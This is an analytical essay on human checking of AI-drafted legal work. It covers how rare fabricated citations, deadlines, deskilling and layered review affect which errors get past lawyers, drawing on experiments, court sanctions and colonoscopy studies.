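Each false citation from the better tool is almost twice as likely to get past checking, but the tool produces so few that only three remain. A tenfold improvement reduces the total even if nobody checks anything. With a smaller improvement and no checking, more false citations get through than with the original tool and checking, unless the better tool's error rate is below 1.6%.

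If people keep checking and miss 30%, volume has to rise more than fivefold before total errors exceed the original 16. The better tool could also do more harm overall if each remaining error did more than five times as much harm.

Models also don't always improve. GPT-5.1 fabricated citations about five times as often as the best GPT-4o release. Suppose a firm's lawyers were used to GPT-4o and missed 30% of its fabricated citations, or about 4 in every 1,000 citations it gave. If they checked GPT-5.1's work the same way, they would miss about 20 in every 1,000.

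The share of missed errors can also rise without any change in the reviewers, such as complacency or a changed criterion, because better models may remove the easy errors first. If a draft had 80 easy errors and 20 hard ones, and reviewers missed 18% of the easy ones and 69% of the hard ones, the rates in Beck and colleagues' greenhouse gas experiment, they would miss 28% overall. If a better model left only two easy errors and eight hard ones, they would miss 59%. Telling reviewers to stay alert wouldn't make the hard errors easier to catch.

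### Quick slips and slow lookups

Fleck and Mitroff think that many misses in these experiments happen because people get into the habit of pressing the key for "no tool" and press it before they can stop themselves. To test this, they gave ten other people a key that reversed their previous answer. As tools became rarer, these people missed 8%, 19% and 27% of them before corrections, and 4%, 10% and 10% after corrections.

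Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity had no effect once people could correct themselves. That seems too strong, since 10% is still more than twice 4%, and a test with ten people could easily fail to detect a real difference. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe found that a chance to correct errors reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it, even when people had to slow down (*Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence in visual search*, 2010).

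Slips like these are unlikely to matter much in a careful citation check. Fleck and Mitroff's participants took less than three seconds per screen on average, while a lawyer may spend two minutes on a lookup. The researchers also note that radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, and that one large study found no significant effect of prevalence on their accuracy. Slips would matter more for someone clicking "approve" down a long list of citations.

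Looking up a case usually settles whether it exists, but the rarity of fabrication can still affect whether a lawyer looks it up and what she does if she finds nothing. If she has never come across an invented case, she may assume that this one is real but missing from the database, as Schwartz did with *Varghese*. That assumption becomes more reasonable as fabrication becomes rarer, which makes the remaining fakes easier to explain away.

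Deciding whether a source supports a claim depends much more on judgement, so the reviewer's criterion matters more. But rarity may not shift that criterion in the same direction. Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted further towards answering "nothing there" when they learned after every answer whether they had been right. They also describe experiments in which people sorted items one at a time without feedback and applied a category more broadly as it became rarer, which is the opposite of the low-prevalence effect.

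One experiment asked people whether two photographs showed the same unfamiliar face. People missed mismatches more often when mismatches were rare, but only if they received feedback. Comparing a claim with a court opinion is a similar task, and lawyers rarely find out whether they judged it correctly. A lawyer who sees few misapplied citations might even become too strict and object to harmless paraphrases.

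All 62 comparisons in the meta-analysis used visual searches, so we can't assume that lawyers will miss 30% of misapplied citations when only 1% of citations are wrong. A direct test would put the same misapplied citations into two sets of AI drafts, one with many other errors and one with almost none, and compare how many of them lawyers caught in each set.

### Verification drift

Armin Alimardani, who teaches law at the University of Wollongong in Australia, uses the term "verification drift" for the way people who start out cautious about AI output gradually come to trust it and feel less need to check. In *Borderline disaster* (2025), Alimardani studied assignments by law students who had been taught to verify AI output and given feedback on their attempts to use it. Many still submitted false material.

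Alimardani describes the course in an article for LSJ, an Australian legal magazine. Students wrote a report on the ethical and legal issues around self-driving vehicles. He encouraged them to use AI, and they practised writing prompts, recognising the limits of AI and verifying its answers. They also had to submit a note on how they had used it. Of the 72 students, 28 agreed to let him study their assignments.

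Completely fabricated sources were rare. More often, students cited a real source for something it did not say. One wrote that self-driving vehicles could remove nine out of ten cars in urban areas. The source made that claim about shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city. Another wrote that driverless mining trucks had moved more than 5 billion tons of material in 2021–22, but the source gave only the tonnage, not the period.

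The study doesn't show that these students checked less over time. Alimardani read the finished assignments and offered drift as one "possible explanation" for the errors. He didn't count how often students checked at the start and end of the work, and he had no comparison group without the training. The same errors could appear if students never checked, or if they opened the sources and missed the differences. The 28 volunteers may also have been more or less careful than the 44 students who didn't take part.

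To detect drift, a researcher would have to record which sources each student opened, and when. If students opened most of the sources for their first few AI answers and hardly any for the last few, that would be good evidence of drift, provided the later claims needed checking just as much.

Alimardani also overlooked several of the plausible inaccuracies when he first read the assignments. He found them only when he spent several hours on each assignment, comparing every claim with its source, and he writes that he probably wouldn't have found many of the problems without the study. Lack of time is a more likely explanation for his own misses than drift.

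## Deadlines, workload and the amount of checking done

Alimardani needed several hours per assignment to find his students' errors, and most reviewers don't have that long. At the speeds assumed earlier, a lawyer would take about eight and a half hours to look up 30 citations and read the cases. If she has only two hours, she could look up all 30 but read only the four most important cases, or skim each opinion for two minutes. She could also accept the AI's claim as soon as she finds a passage that seems to fit.

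A researcher could tell these apart by recording which sources she opened, how much of each she read and what mistakes she made.

| How she saves time | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Checks fewer citations | She opens fewer sources but catches as many errors as before in those she opens |
| Checks each one less thoroughly | She reads less of each source, accepts more false claims and also rejects more true ones |
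| Accepts the AI's claim sooner | She accepts more false claims but rejects fewer true ones, and the change is smaller if she reads the source before seeing the claim |

In signal detection terms, hurried reading lowers a checker's sensitivity (d′), and accepting claims sooner raises her criterion (c) for calling a claim false. She may do both at once.

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey directly measured how much of an X-ray image participants had seen before deciding, by making them uncover parts of it with the mouse. Software could measure citation checking in a similar way by logging which pages of a court opinion a lawyer had opened.

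### Experiments on time pressure

Most experiments record only people's answers and response times, and their results conflict on whether people rely more on a machine when they are in a hurry.

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) found the clearest increase in overreliance. Participants recruited online chose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a correct but second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20%. The researchers counted an answer as overreliance when it matched an AI recommendation that was wrong or second-best.

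In their second experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with or without on-screen timers. One timer allowed 60 seconds per alien and turned red at zero, but people could continue after that. A second-best medicine earned half marks. Each cell below gives the result without timers, then with them.

| | Average score | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
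| AI's answer first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first, then the AI's | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

When people saw the AI's answer first, the timers raised overreliance by 18 percentage points (p = 0.008) but lowered the average score by only three. The 18 points may overstate how much more people deferred to the AI, because the timers also made people without AI do much worse, and some mistakes that hurried people make on their own will happen to match the AI's. This is especially likely with the second-best medicines, which look right because the rules allow them.

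In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. Overreliance on answers shown first was 51% without timers and 56% with them, not a significant difference (p = 0.13). But people who had worked with timers kept working fast after the timers disappeared, which made the two conditions more alike. If lawyers do the same, someone who learns to skim during a busy month may keep skimming afterwards.

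Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all of them pathologists. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with predictions from a working AI system. For half of the images in each round, they had a ten-second countdown. The researchers measured reliance as

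reliance = |final − own| / (|final − own| + |final − AI|)

A pathologist who first estimated 20%, saw the AI predict 40% and then answered 30% had moved halfway to the AI's figure, so her reliance was 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017).

The countdown did not make the pathologists abandon correct answers more often. Rosbach and colleagues counted how often a pathologist started on the correct side of 25%, a threshold that matters for genetic testing, and moved to the wrong side when the AI was wrong. This happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it, about 7% each. These errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 28 percentage points from the true value compared with 19, but the cases were so few and the errors so varied that the difference could easily be due to chance. Some of the pathologists might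 also have changed their estimates on a second look without any AI.

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect luggage X-rays, with or without advice from an automated aid. When the advice came before people's own inspection, having less time made both groups do worse. When it came afterwards, having less time harmed only the group without the aid. Rosbach and colleagues say Rieger and Manzey found that people relied less on automation when time was short. The performance results alone don't show this, because people can do worse by following bad advice or by ignoring good advice. But people with the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone, so they must have rejected some good advice.

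### Why the results differ

The most relevant difference between these tasks is how much time a person saves by accepting the AI's answer. Without timers, people took well over a minute to work through the rules for each alien, so copying the AI could save a lot of time. A pathologist can estimate tumour cells by eye in a few seconds, and checking the AI's estimate takes about as long, so ten seconds may have been enough for both. Citation checking is more like the alien task, because accepting a citation without checking it saves minutes.

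The effect of a deadline also depends on whether people see the AI's answer before or after giving their own. Someone who has already answered needs extra time to consider advice, so a deadline may lead her to ignore it. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people answered before they saw the AI's recommendation. Giving them less time to revise their answer usually reduced their reliance on the AI, while giving them less time for the first answer had no consistent effect. A lawyer reviewing an AI draft normally sees the citation before forming a view of her own, and keeping it is quickest. Swaroop and colleagues also summarise work by Rastogi and colleagues, who found that people given more time were less anchored to the AI's answer and made more use of their own knowledge.

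Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues asked people to match missiles to missions with an automated aid. They used the aid more often when time ran short, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly.

Relying more on a machine can improve results. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people looking for targets in a simulated drone task depended more on an automated aid when they were under time pressure, which helped their overall performance when the aid was highly reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a similar result by Rice and Keller (2009), in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a very reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone.

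That benefit doesn't apply to citation checking, where the purpose is to catch the few errors the AI makes. If 1.23% of citations are fabricated, a reviewer who accepts every citation will be right almost 99% of the time but catch no fabrications.

### Lack of time as an explanation in court

Lawyers sometimes tell judges that they were too busy to check their citations. In *Dehghani v. Castro* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico sanctioned Felipe Millan, who represented a woman in immigration detention. After the government removed her from the country, the court gave him eight days to explain whether it could still hear her case. Millan said other hearings left him too little time, so he bought the brief for $750 from a freelance lawyer through LAWCLERK, an outsourcing company. He made minimal changes, mostly to formatting, and did not read the cases it cited.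 Six of them did not exist. Millan later told the court that another thirteen did not contain the quoted words or support the statements they were cited for.

A magistrate judge fined Millan $1,500, twice the price of the brief. The magistrate thought AI had probably invented the cases, but the district judge wrote in *Dehghani v. Castro* that this was not certain. The district judge upheld the penalty and described Millan as "apparently overburdened", but did not treat that as an excuse. The New Mexico Supreme Court expects lawyers to take on only as many cases as they can manage effectively.

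Lack of time explains Millan's decision to buy the brief better than it explains his failure to check it. Looking up all 19 citations would have taken about 40 minutes at two minutes each, and would have exposed the six invented cases. When the court demanded copies, he filed an account of the errors within three days. He also said he hadn't checked because he could not imagine a licensed lawyer making up cases. His office did review the briefs it bought for appeals courts, he said, so he may have saved his checking for the documents he considered most important. Money may have mattered too, because he was working for a flat fee of $4,000 and would have earned nothing extra for checking.

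A lawyer's plea of overwork is self-serving and can't settle what caused the failure. Overwork sounds better to a judge than not caring, and it is hard for others to establish how busy the lawyer was. Even a lawyer who really was busy might not have checked the citations if she had had more time. Liu and colleagues write that lawyers commonly blame lack of time, but they cite only *Dehghani* for this. In *Lipe v. Albuquerque Public Schools* (2025), a lawyer blamed "significant time constraints" along with clerical error, the amount of case material and incorrect citations left over from early research. The main cause could have been any of these or something else.

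Deadlines are also sometimes more flexible than they seem. National Law Review's *Judge Issues Public Admonition + $12,000 Sanctions for Hallucinations* describes a patent case in Kansas in which a lawyer under personal stress used ChatGPT for the first time. He meant to check the citations but never did, and he filed on time without asking for an extension or for help from the other lawyers on the case.

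A reviewer who receives a document late has a more convincing explanation for missing a false citation, because someone else used up the time. Many American courts require an out-of-state lawyer to work with local counsel, a lawyer licensed in that state who also signs the filings. Keckley (2026), writing for Law360, reports a November 2026 ruling by a federal magistrate judge in Delaware about a brief that cited authorities invented by AI. The judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules of professional conduct but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. Local counsel said that he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility, and he appears to be the one who was not sanctioned.

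A lawyer who receives a draft earlier may still not check its citations. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Nonexistent Case Citations on Both Sides* (2026) quotes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a Mississippi ruling that sanctioned a local lawyer named Ridgeway. She received copies of the proposed filings and discussed their substance with the out-of-state lawyer who wrote them, but did not review the citations before filing. The judge found that she had been careless but had not acted in bad faith. More notice might have helped the Delaware lawyer, but Ridgeway evidently did not see checking the citations as part of her review.

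### Why small firms dominate the known cases

If overwork is a major cause of false citations, small firms with little support might file more of them. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed 114 American cases from Charlotin's database, covering June 2023 to early October 2025. She excluded people representing themselves and looked up the size of each law firm, sometimes guessing whether a lawyer worked alone. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 65 (50.4%) were solo practices, 51 (39.5%) were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers, and 11 were larger firms.

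Pfefferkorn suggests that these lawyers struggle with heavy caseloads, too little support, and health or family problems. Her figures don't test this, because they don't include each lawyer's caseload. They also don't show that small firms make more errors per filing, since she describes the whole profession as "dominated by small and solo practices".

Whether a small firm's filing is more likely than a larger firm's to end up in the database depends on how many filings small firms produce. If they wrote half of all court filings, a 90% share of the known cases would mean that each of their filings was nine times as likely to end up there. If they wrote 80%, each would be 2.25 times as likely, and if they wrote 90%, equally likely.

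If small firms do have a higher rate, lack of access to commercial databases might contribute. But it only weakly explains invented cases, because a free search on CourtListener finds most real ones. Some of the lawyers probably had access anyway. Of the 34 cases that identified an AI tool, six involved Westlaw's tools and three involved LexisNexis's. Access matters more for pinpoint citations and for checking whether a case is still good law.

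A solo lawyer also has nobody else to read the brief before filing it. This seems a more plausible disadvantage, although five lawyers signed the Kansas filings and none verified the citations. Large firms have had failures too. Krebs (2026) reports in *Richards Layton Atty Fined For AI Gaffe, Firm Not Sanctioned* that a Delaware judge fined a lawyer at Richards, Layton & Finger, one of the state's largest firms, $2,500 for failing to verify a brief with AI errors.

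Small firms may also be more likely to get caught. In Pfefferkorn's sample, the plaintiff's side submitted the false citations in 56% of cases and the defendant's side in 31%. Many plaintiffs are individuals represented by small firms, suing companies whose lawyers have the time and money to look up every case. A careful opponent can find the errors quickly. In the Delaware Court of Chancery case *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al.*, the defendants pointed out fictitious citations and fabricated quotations five days after the plaintiffs filed their brief, according to a letter in the case. If a large firm's opponents are less able to check, or the firm corrects its mistakes before a judge writes about them, fewer of its errors will reach the database.

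Researchers could isolate the effect of workload by comparing filings by the same lawyers in busy and quiet periods. Each lawyer's firm, databases and colleagues would stay much the same. The researchers would have to check every citation themselves, because counting only the errors that courts found would again confuse how often lawyers make errors with how often they are caught.

### How expected savings reduce the time for checking

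AI can also create time pressure for the people checking its work. A partner or client who sees a model draft a brief in minutes may base the deadline on the drafting time and forget to allow time for checking.

Suppose a brief used to take 20 hours. The largest time saving in the trial by Schwarcz and colleagues was 37%, which would reduce this to 12.6 hours. If the partner expects AI to halve the work and allows ten hours, the lawyer is 2.6 hours short. She has to finish writing the brief before she files it, but she can skip checking the citations. At 15 minutes per case, 2.6 hours is enough to read about ten cases. The real shortage could be larger, because a court requires more checking than that trial did.

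A heavier workload can have the same effect as a shorter deadline. In a 40-hour week, a lawyer could write two briefs at 20 hours each, or three at 12.6 hours each. If the firm gives her four because AI has made her faster, she again has ten hours for each. Flat fees encourage this, since a lawyer who charges by the case earns more by taking another case than by checking the last one more carefully.

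There is little direct evidence of how often firms fill the time AI saves with more work. LAWCLERK's advertising, quoted in the *Dehghani* order, promises that outsourcing lets lawyers "bill more hours, reduce overhead and increase profit". This suggests firms have a reason to fill saved time with more work, but it is a sales pitch for freelance lawyers. Pfefferkorn cites a report by 404 Media, a technology news site, that the legal industry is under great pressure to use AI. Neither source measured deadlines or caseloads before and after a firm adopted AI.

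Some evidence suggests that AI increases the amount of text to check. Newer models' drafts contain more citations, and Liu and colleagues quote a federal court in Virginia's observation that AI helps people without lawyers to draft voluminous pleadings. But they only predict that the total number of filings will grow. Even if it did, researchers would still need to know how many hours lawyers and clerks had for each filing.

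## Whether relying on AI weakens the skill needed to check

Extra time helps a reviewer only if she can recognise a false claim when she reads the source. People who warn that AI erodes this ability call the problem deskilling, but they use the word for three things. One is skill decay, in which a lawyer gets worse at reading court opinions through lack of practice. Another is failure to acquire the skill, in which a new lawyer never learns to read opinions well because AI has summarised them for her since her first week. The third is only apparent deskilling, in which a lawyer can still read opinions well but makes less effort because she expects the AI to be right.

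All three lead to the same missed errors, but they need different remedies. A lawyer who has stopped trying should improve as soon as she has a good reason to try. One whose skill has decayed needs practice, though probably less than a beginner would. One who never had the skill needs teaching.

Deskilling also matters much more for some parts of a citation check than for others. Looking up a case takes a database and a few minutes of instruction, so a lawyer who hasn't done it for years could easily relearn it. Comparing a quotation with the original takes patience but little expertise. Judging whether an opinion supports a claim takes knowledge of the law and practice at reading opinions. Lawyers who lost skill could therefore miss many misapplied citations, though they would be little worse at catching fabricated ones.

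### Experienced doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence of skill decay comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

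This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The later patients were slightly younger, which should have lowered the detection rate, but more of them were men, which should have raised it. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result. Workload is harder to rule out. The centres did 795 eligible colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The number rose because Poland had suspended its national screening programme and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from the waiting list. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that fatigue or haste alone could have led doctors to find fewer growths.

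The results with AI switched on also make the fall harder to interpret. Doctors found growths in 25.3% of those patients, more than the 22.4% without AI but less than the 28.4% before the centres had it. Across all the later colonoscopies, with and without AI, the detection rate was about 24%. A heavier workload or a change in the patients could lower the rates both with and without AI, but so could deskilling if the AI made up for only part of the lost skill. Rates also fell furthest at the two centres where they had initially been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones.

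Even if AI did cause the fall, lost skill is not the most likely reason. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of almost 28 years' experience. The later data include only about 39 AI-assisted colonoscopies per doctor, though that leaves out the first 100 procedures at each centre. Osmani doubted that doctors could lose a skill so quickly and thought they might have changed their habits instead. For example, they may have got used to waiting for the AI to mark something and searched less carefully when it was off. The researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent examining the bowel, which would have been useful evidence of effort.

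Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, interpret the change as "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors who can rely on AI to spot growths may pay more attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. That would be a sensible use of their time while the AI is working, but the study didn't measure whether the doctors got better at anything else. In their reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two of his co-authors call the study hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to test whether the effect is real.

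A larger Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again, and measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
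| Six with more than 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the less experienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount while using AI. Neither group did significantly better or worse after using it than before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so any deskilling in Poland may have been temporary. If so, it was more likely a change of habit than a lasting loss of skill.

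The Norwegian study doesn't rule out a loss of skill either. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval for the odds of finding a polyp is 24% lower to 12% higher after AI, so a fall from 28% to about 23% is possible. These doctors also got no measurable benefit from the AI, and if they largely ignored it, the study was a weak test of what relying on it does. The less experienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden some loss of skill. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

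Some commentators treat the Polish result as more certain than it is. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, calls it the clearest real-world demonstration that continuous AI support can reduce unaided performance, and warns of similar effects in psychology. Sánchez is more careful and writes that such evidence doesn't establish how large or lasting the effects are.

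### Which skills pilots kept

Pilots have relied on automation for much longer than doctors have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) studied how prolonged use of automation had affected pilots' ability to fly by hand. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. Sometimes the pilots flew by hand with a computer showing them where to steer, and at other times they had to work that out from the instruments.

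The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) gives the example of keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating this mental picture was "flat-out intellectual work", and that his team saw the more worrying problems there.

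By analogy, a lawyer who relies on AI would keep the ability to search a database longer than the ability to follow a court's reasoning. But the researchers compared levels of automation, not the same pilots before and after years of automated flying. Some of the mental tasks may be harder, and the pilots might have struggled with them early in their careers too.

### Learning a new skill with AI

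There is better evidence that AI can prevent people from acquiring a skill in the first place, because researchers can randomly assign beginners to learn with or without it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study for Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this with 52 software developers who all knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could ask an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

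The developers with AI scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than those without it (p = 0.010). Anthropic gives the averages as 50% and 67%, although 4.15 points out of 27 is a gap of about 15 percentage points, not 17. The developers with AI finished the tasks about two minutes faster, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, which involve finding what is wrong with a piece of code and are the part of the quiz most like checking an AI's work. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned more about debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them by themselves.

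How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal. The researchers watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use.

| How they used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
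| Had it do everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Began with questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The seven people who asked the AI only about concepts scored about as well as the average developer without AI. Those who kept asking it to fix or check their code did worst and took longest, much as asking Claude to correct its own quotations didn't help Wilkins. But these groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the AI. Those who asked about concepts may already have been more curious or more capable, so we can't conclude that the others would have learned as much by doing the same.

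The quiz also came immediately after the tasks, so we can't tell from it whether the difference would have lasted. The developers knew there would be a quiz, but the researchers paid them a flat $150 and told them to work as fast as they could. That pressure is realistic for a busy office, but it probably discouraged some of them from stopping to learn.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises other trials, which have had conflicting results. In a set of trials with 1,222 participants, AI improved people's immediate performance, but they did about 0.42 standard deviations worse afterwards without it. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. Fan and colleagues found that ChatGPT improved 117 participants' essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned. In Contractor and Reyes's trial with 211 people,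 those with an AI assistant later scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a supervised test without it, and most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had used the AI to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

In several of these studies, people who asked the AI for explanations tended to learn better, whether the overall effect of AI was good or bad. This is only a correlation in each study, because people chose how to use the AI. A trial that randomly assigned some people to an assistant that explains but won't write the answer would be much more convincing.

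AI may also have taught some doctors to do better without it. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study from Kraków, examined the independent work of six endoscopists and found better quality measures among those who had trained with AI than among those trained conventionally. With so few people, one or two talented trainees could account for the difference. The less experienced doctors in the Norwegian study also found more polyps after using AI than before, but the improvement almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for differences between the patients and other factors.

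### The feedback argument

Some writers argue that deskilling is a vicious cycle. People who rely on AI practise less, so they become worse at reviewing its work, depend on it more and practise even less. *Flight rules for clinical AI* describes this cycle in aviation, where one senior pilot called younger colleagues who couldn't manage without the computer's guidance "children of the magenta line", after the colour of the route on their displays. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* traces a related idea to Bainbridge's paper "Ironies of Automation", which described how machines designed to improve human abilities can reduce them.

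The evidence is much better for the early steps of this argument than for the later ones.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People who use AI practise less | Measured over a short task. Developers with AI spent less time writing code and met fewer errors |
| People who practise less have less skill | Measured for beginners in a single session. Mixed for experts, given the Polish and Norwegian results |
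| People with less skill review AI output less well | Indirect. Inexperienced radiologists followed wrong suggestions more often in Dratsch's experiment, but they had never had the experts' skill to lose |
| People who review less well come to depend more on AI | Not measured in these studies. Lee's survey found less critical thinking among people with less confidence in their own ability, which is only a correlation |

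None of these studies followed the same people through all four steps. If the argument is right, unaided performance should get worse the longer people use AI. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline. This is some evidence against the cycle, but the doctors also gained experience during those years, which could have hidden a loss.

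Accidents are weak evidence for the cycle because they can have other explanations. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* uses the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 as an example of skill degradation. But the contributing cause it quotes from the accident report is "the absence of any training" in flying by hand at high altitude. Those pilots may never have had the skill, in which case more practice at what they already knew would not have replaced the training.

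A decline in skill also doesn't necessarily let more errors through, because a better tool makes fewer errors. But a firm that lets its lawyers' skill decline is relying on its AI to improve fast enough to compensate, and GPT-5.1's higher fabrication rate shows that newer models aren't always more accurate.

Aviation has responded mainly by making sure that pilots keep practising. According to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, the US Federal Aviation Administration tells airlines that pilots must maintain their manual flying skills and keep checking whether the automation's output is reasonable. The article recommends the same approach for surgeons, with regular tests of what they can do without AI. Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled periods of work with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well doctors perform with and without it. These records would at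 least reveal a decline that a hospital could easily miss if it measured only AI-assisted results.

### Junior staff who learned by checking

Junior lawyers and the students who edit American law journals have traditionally done much of the cite-checking. The work is tedious, and parts of it, such as confirming the page a decision starts on, teach very little. But checking that a case supports a sentence requires reading the case, and someone who has done this several hundred times has seen how courts reason and how lawyers stretch a ruling to fit an argument.

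Junior lawyers can lose a lot of practice when an AI tool helps them check citations. If a junior checks 20 briefs a year with 30 citations each and spends 15 minutes reading each case, she reads opinions for 150 hours. If an AI tool flags doubtful citations and she opens only one in ten, she reads for 15 hours. The firm saves 135 hours and may catch as many errors as before if the tool is good, but she loses nine tenths of the reading she used to learn from. Van Zyl calls this kind of loss "inhibition to upskilling", though he warns of it in a commentary and doesn't measure it.

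AI could also give juniors more practice. AI drafts tend to contain more citations, often to less familiar cases, so a junior who checks them properly might read more opinions than her predecessors did. But she would get less practice at finding the right case, which involves reading many cases that turn out to be useless and working out why. If Shen and Tamkin are right that developers learned by struggling with their own errors, some of that apparently wasted time is valuable.

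She will probably learn more from checking if she reads the opinion before the AI's summary, writes down what the court decided and then compares her answer with the AI's, because this exercises the judgement she will need later. If she reads the summary first and only glances at the opinion to confirm it, she gets used to agreeing with the AI. When the two answers differ, she can ask the AI to explain and return to the opinion to see which was right. Doing this with five cases a week would take little more than an hour at the speed assumed here, plus some of a senior lawyer's time to settle the difficult ones.

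The junior lawyer would still need the senior lawyer, because software that detects errors doesn't necessarily detect bad technique. In a letter published alongside van de Sande and colleagues' letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov point out that current colonoscopy systems mark possible growths but don't warn a trainee who withdraws the camera too quickly or leaves part of the bowel wall unexamined. They recommend that trainees have regular sessions without AI, although they acknowledge that the evidence behind training guidelines is scarce. Similarly, a citation tool might flag a claim as wrong without showing the junior that she missed it because she stopped reading before the dissent began, or mistook the losing side's argument for the ruling.

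Experienced lawyers can have the same problem when they move into a new field. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, developers with seven or more years of experience also scored lower on average if they had used AI, because the library was new to them too. A partner with 20 years in employment law who uses AI to draft her first bankruptcy brief is a beginner at judging whether the cited cases support it.

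A firm may not notice for years that its juniors are learning less, because the partners who review their work learned to read cases before AI could summarise them. Until they retire, those partners will keep catching many of the errors the juniors miss.

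## What gets past several reviewers in a row

A partner who reads a junior's brief before filing is a second reviewer, and some documents then go to a third and fourth. If two people each miss 30% of the false citations, and the second is no more likely than usual to miss the ones the first missed, 9% get past both. This calculation assumes that the second person checks as thoroughly as she would if nobody had checked before her.

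Suppose instead that she trusts the first reviewer and checks only a fifth of the citations, chosen at random. She catches 70% of the errors in that fifth, which is 14% of all the errors that reached her. The other 86% get through, so 25.8% of the original errors remain. The formula for two reviewers is

share left = m₁ × [1 − s × (1 − m₂)]

where m₁ is the share of errors the first reviewer misses, s is the share of citations the second one checks, and m₂ is the share of errors she misses among those.

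| How the reviewers work | False citations left |
|---|---|
| One reviewer checks everything | 30% |
| Two reviewers check everything independently | 9% |
| The first checks everything, the second a fifth | 25.8% |
| The first checks everything, four others a fifth each | 16.4% |
| The first checks half, the second a fifth | 55.9% |

Four trusting reviewers therefore catch fewer errors than one who starts over. The 16.4% figure also depends on each of the four picking her own fifth at random. If they all check the same fifth, such as the cases that matter most to the argument, about 24% of the errors remain.

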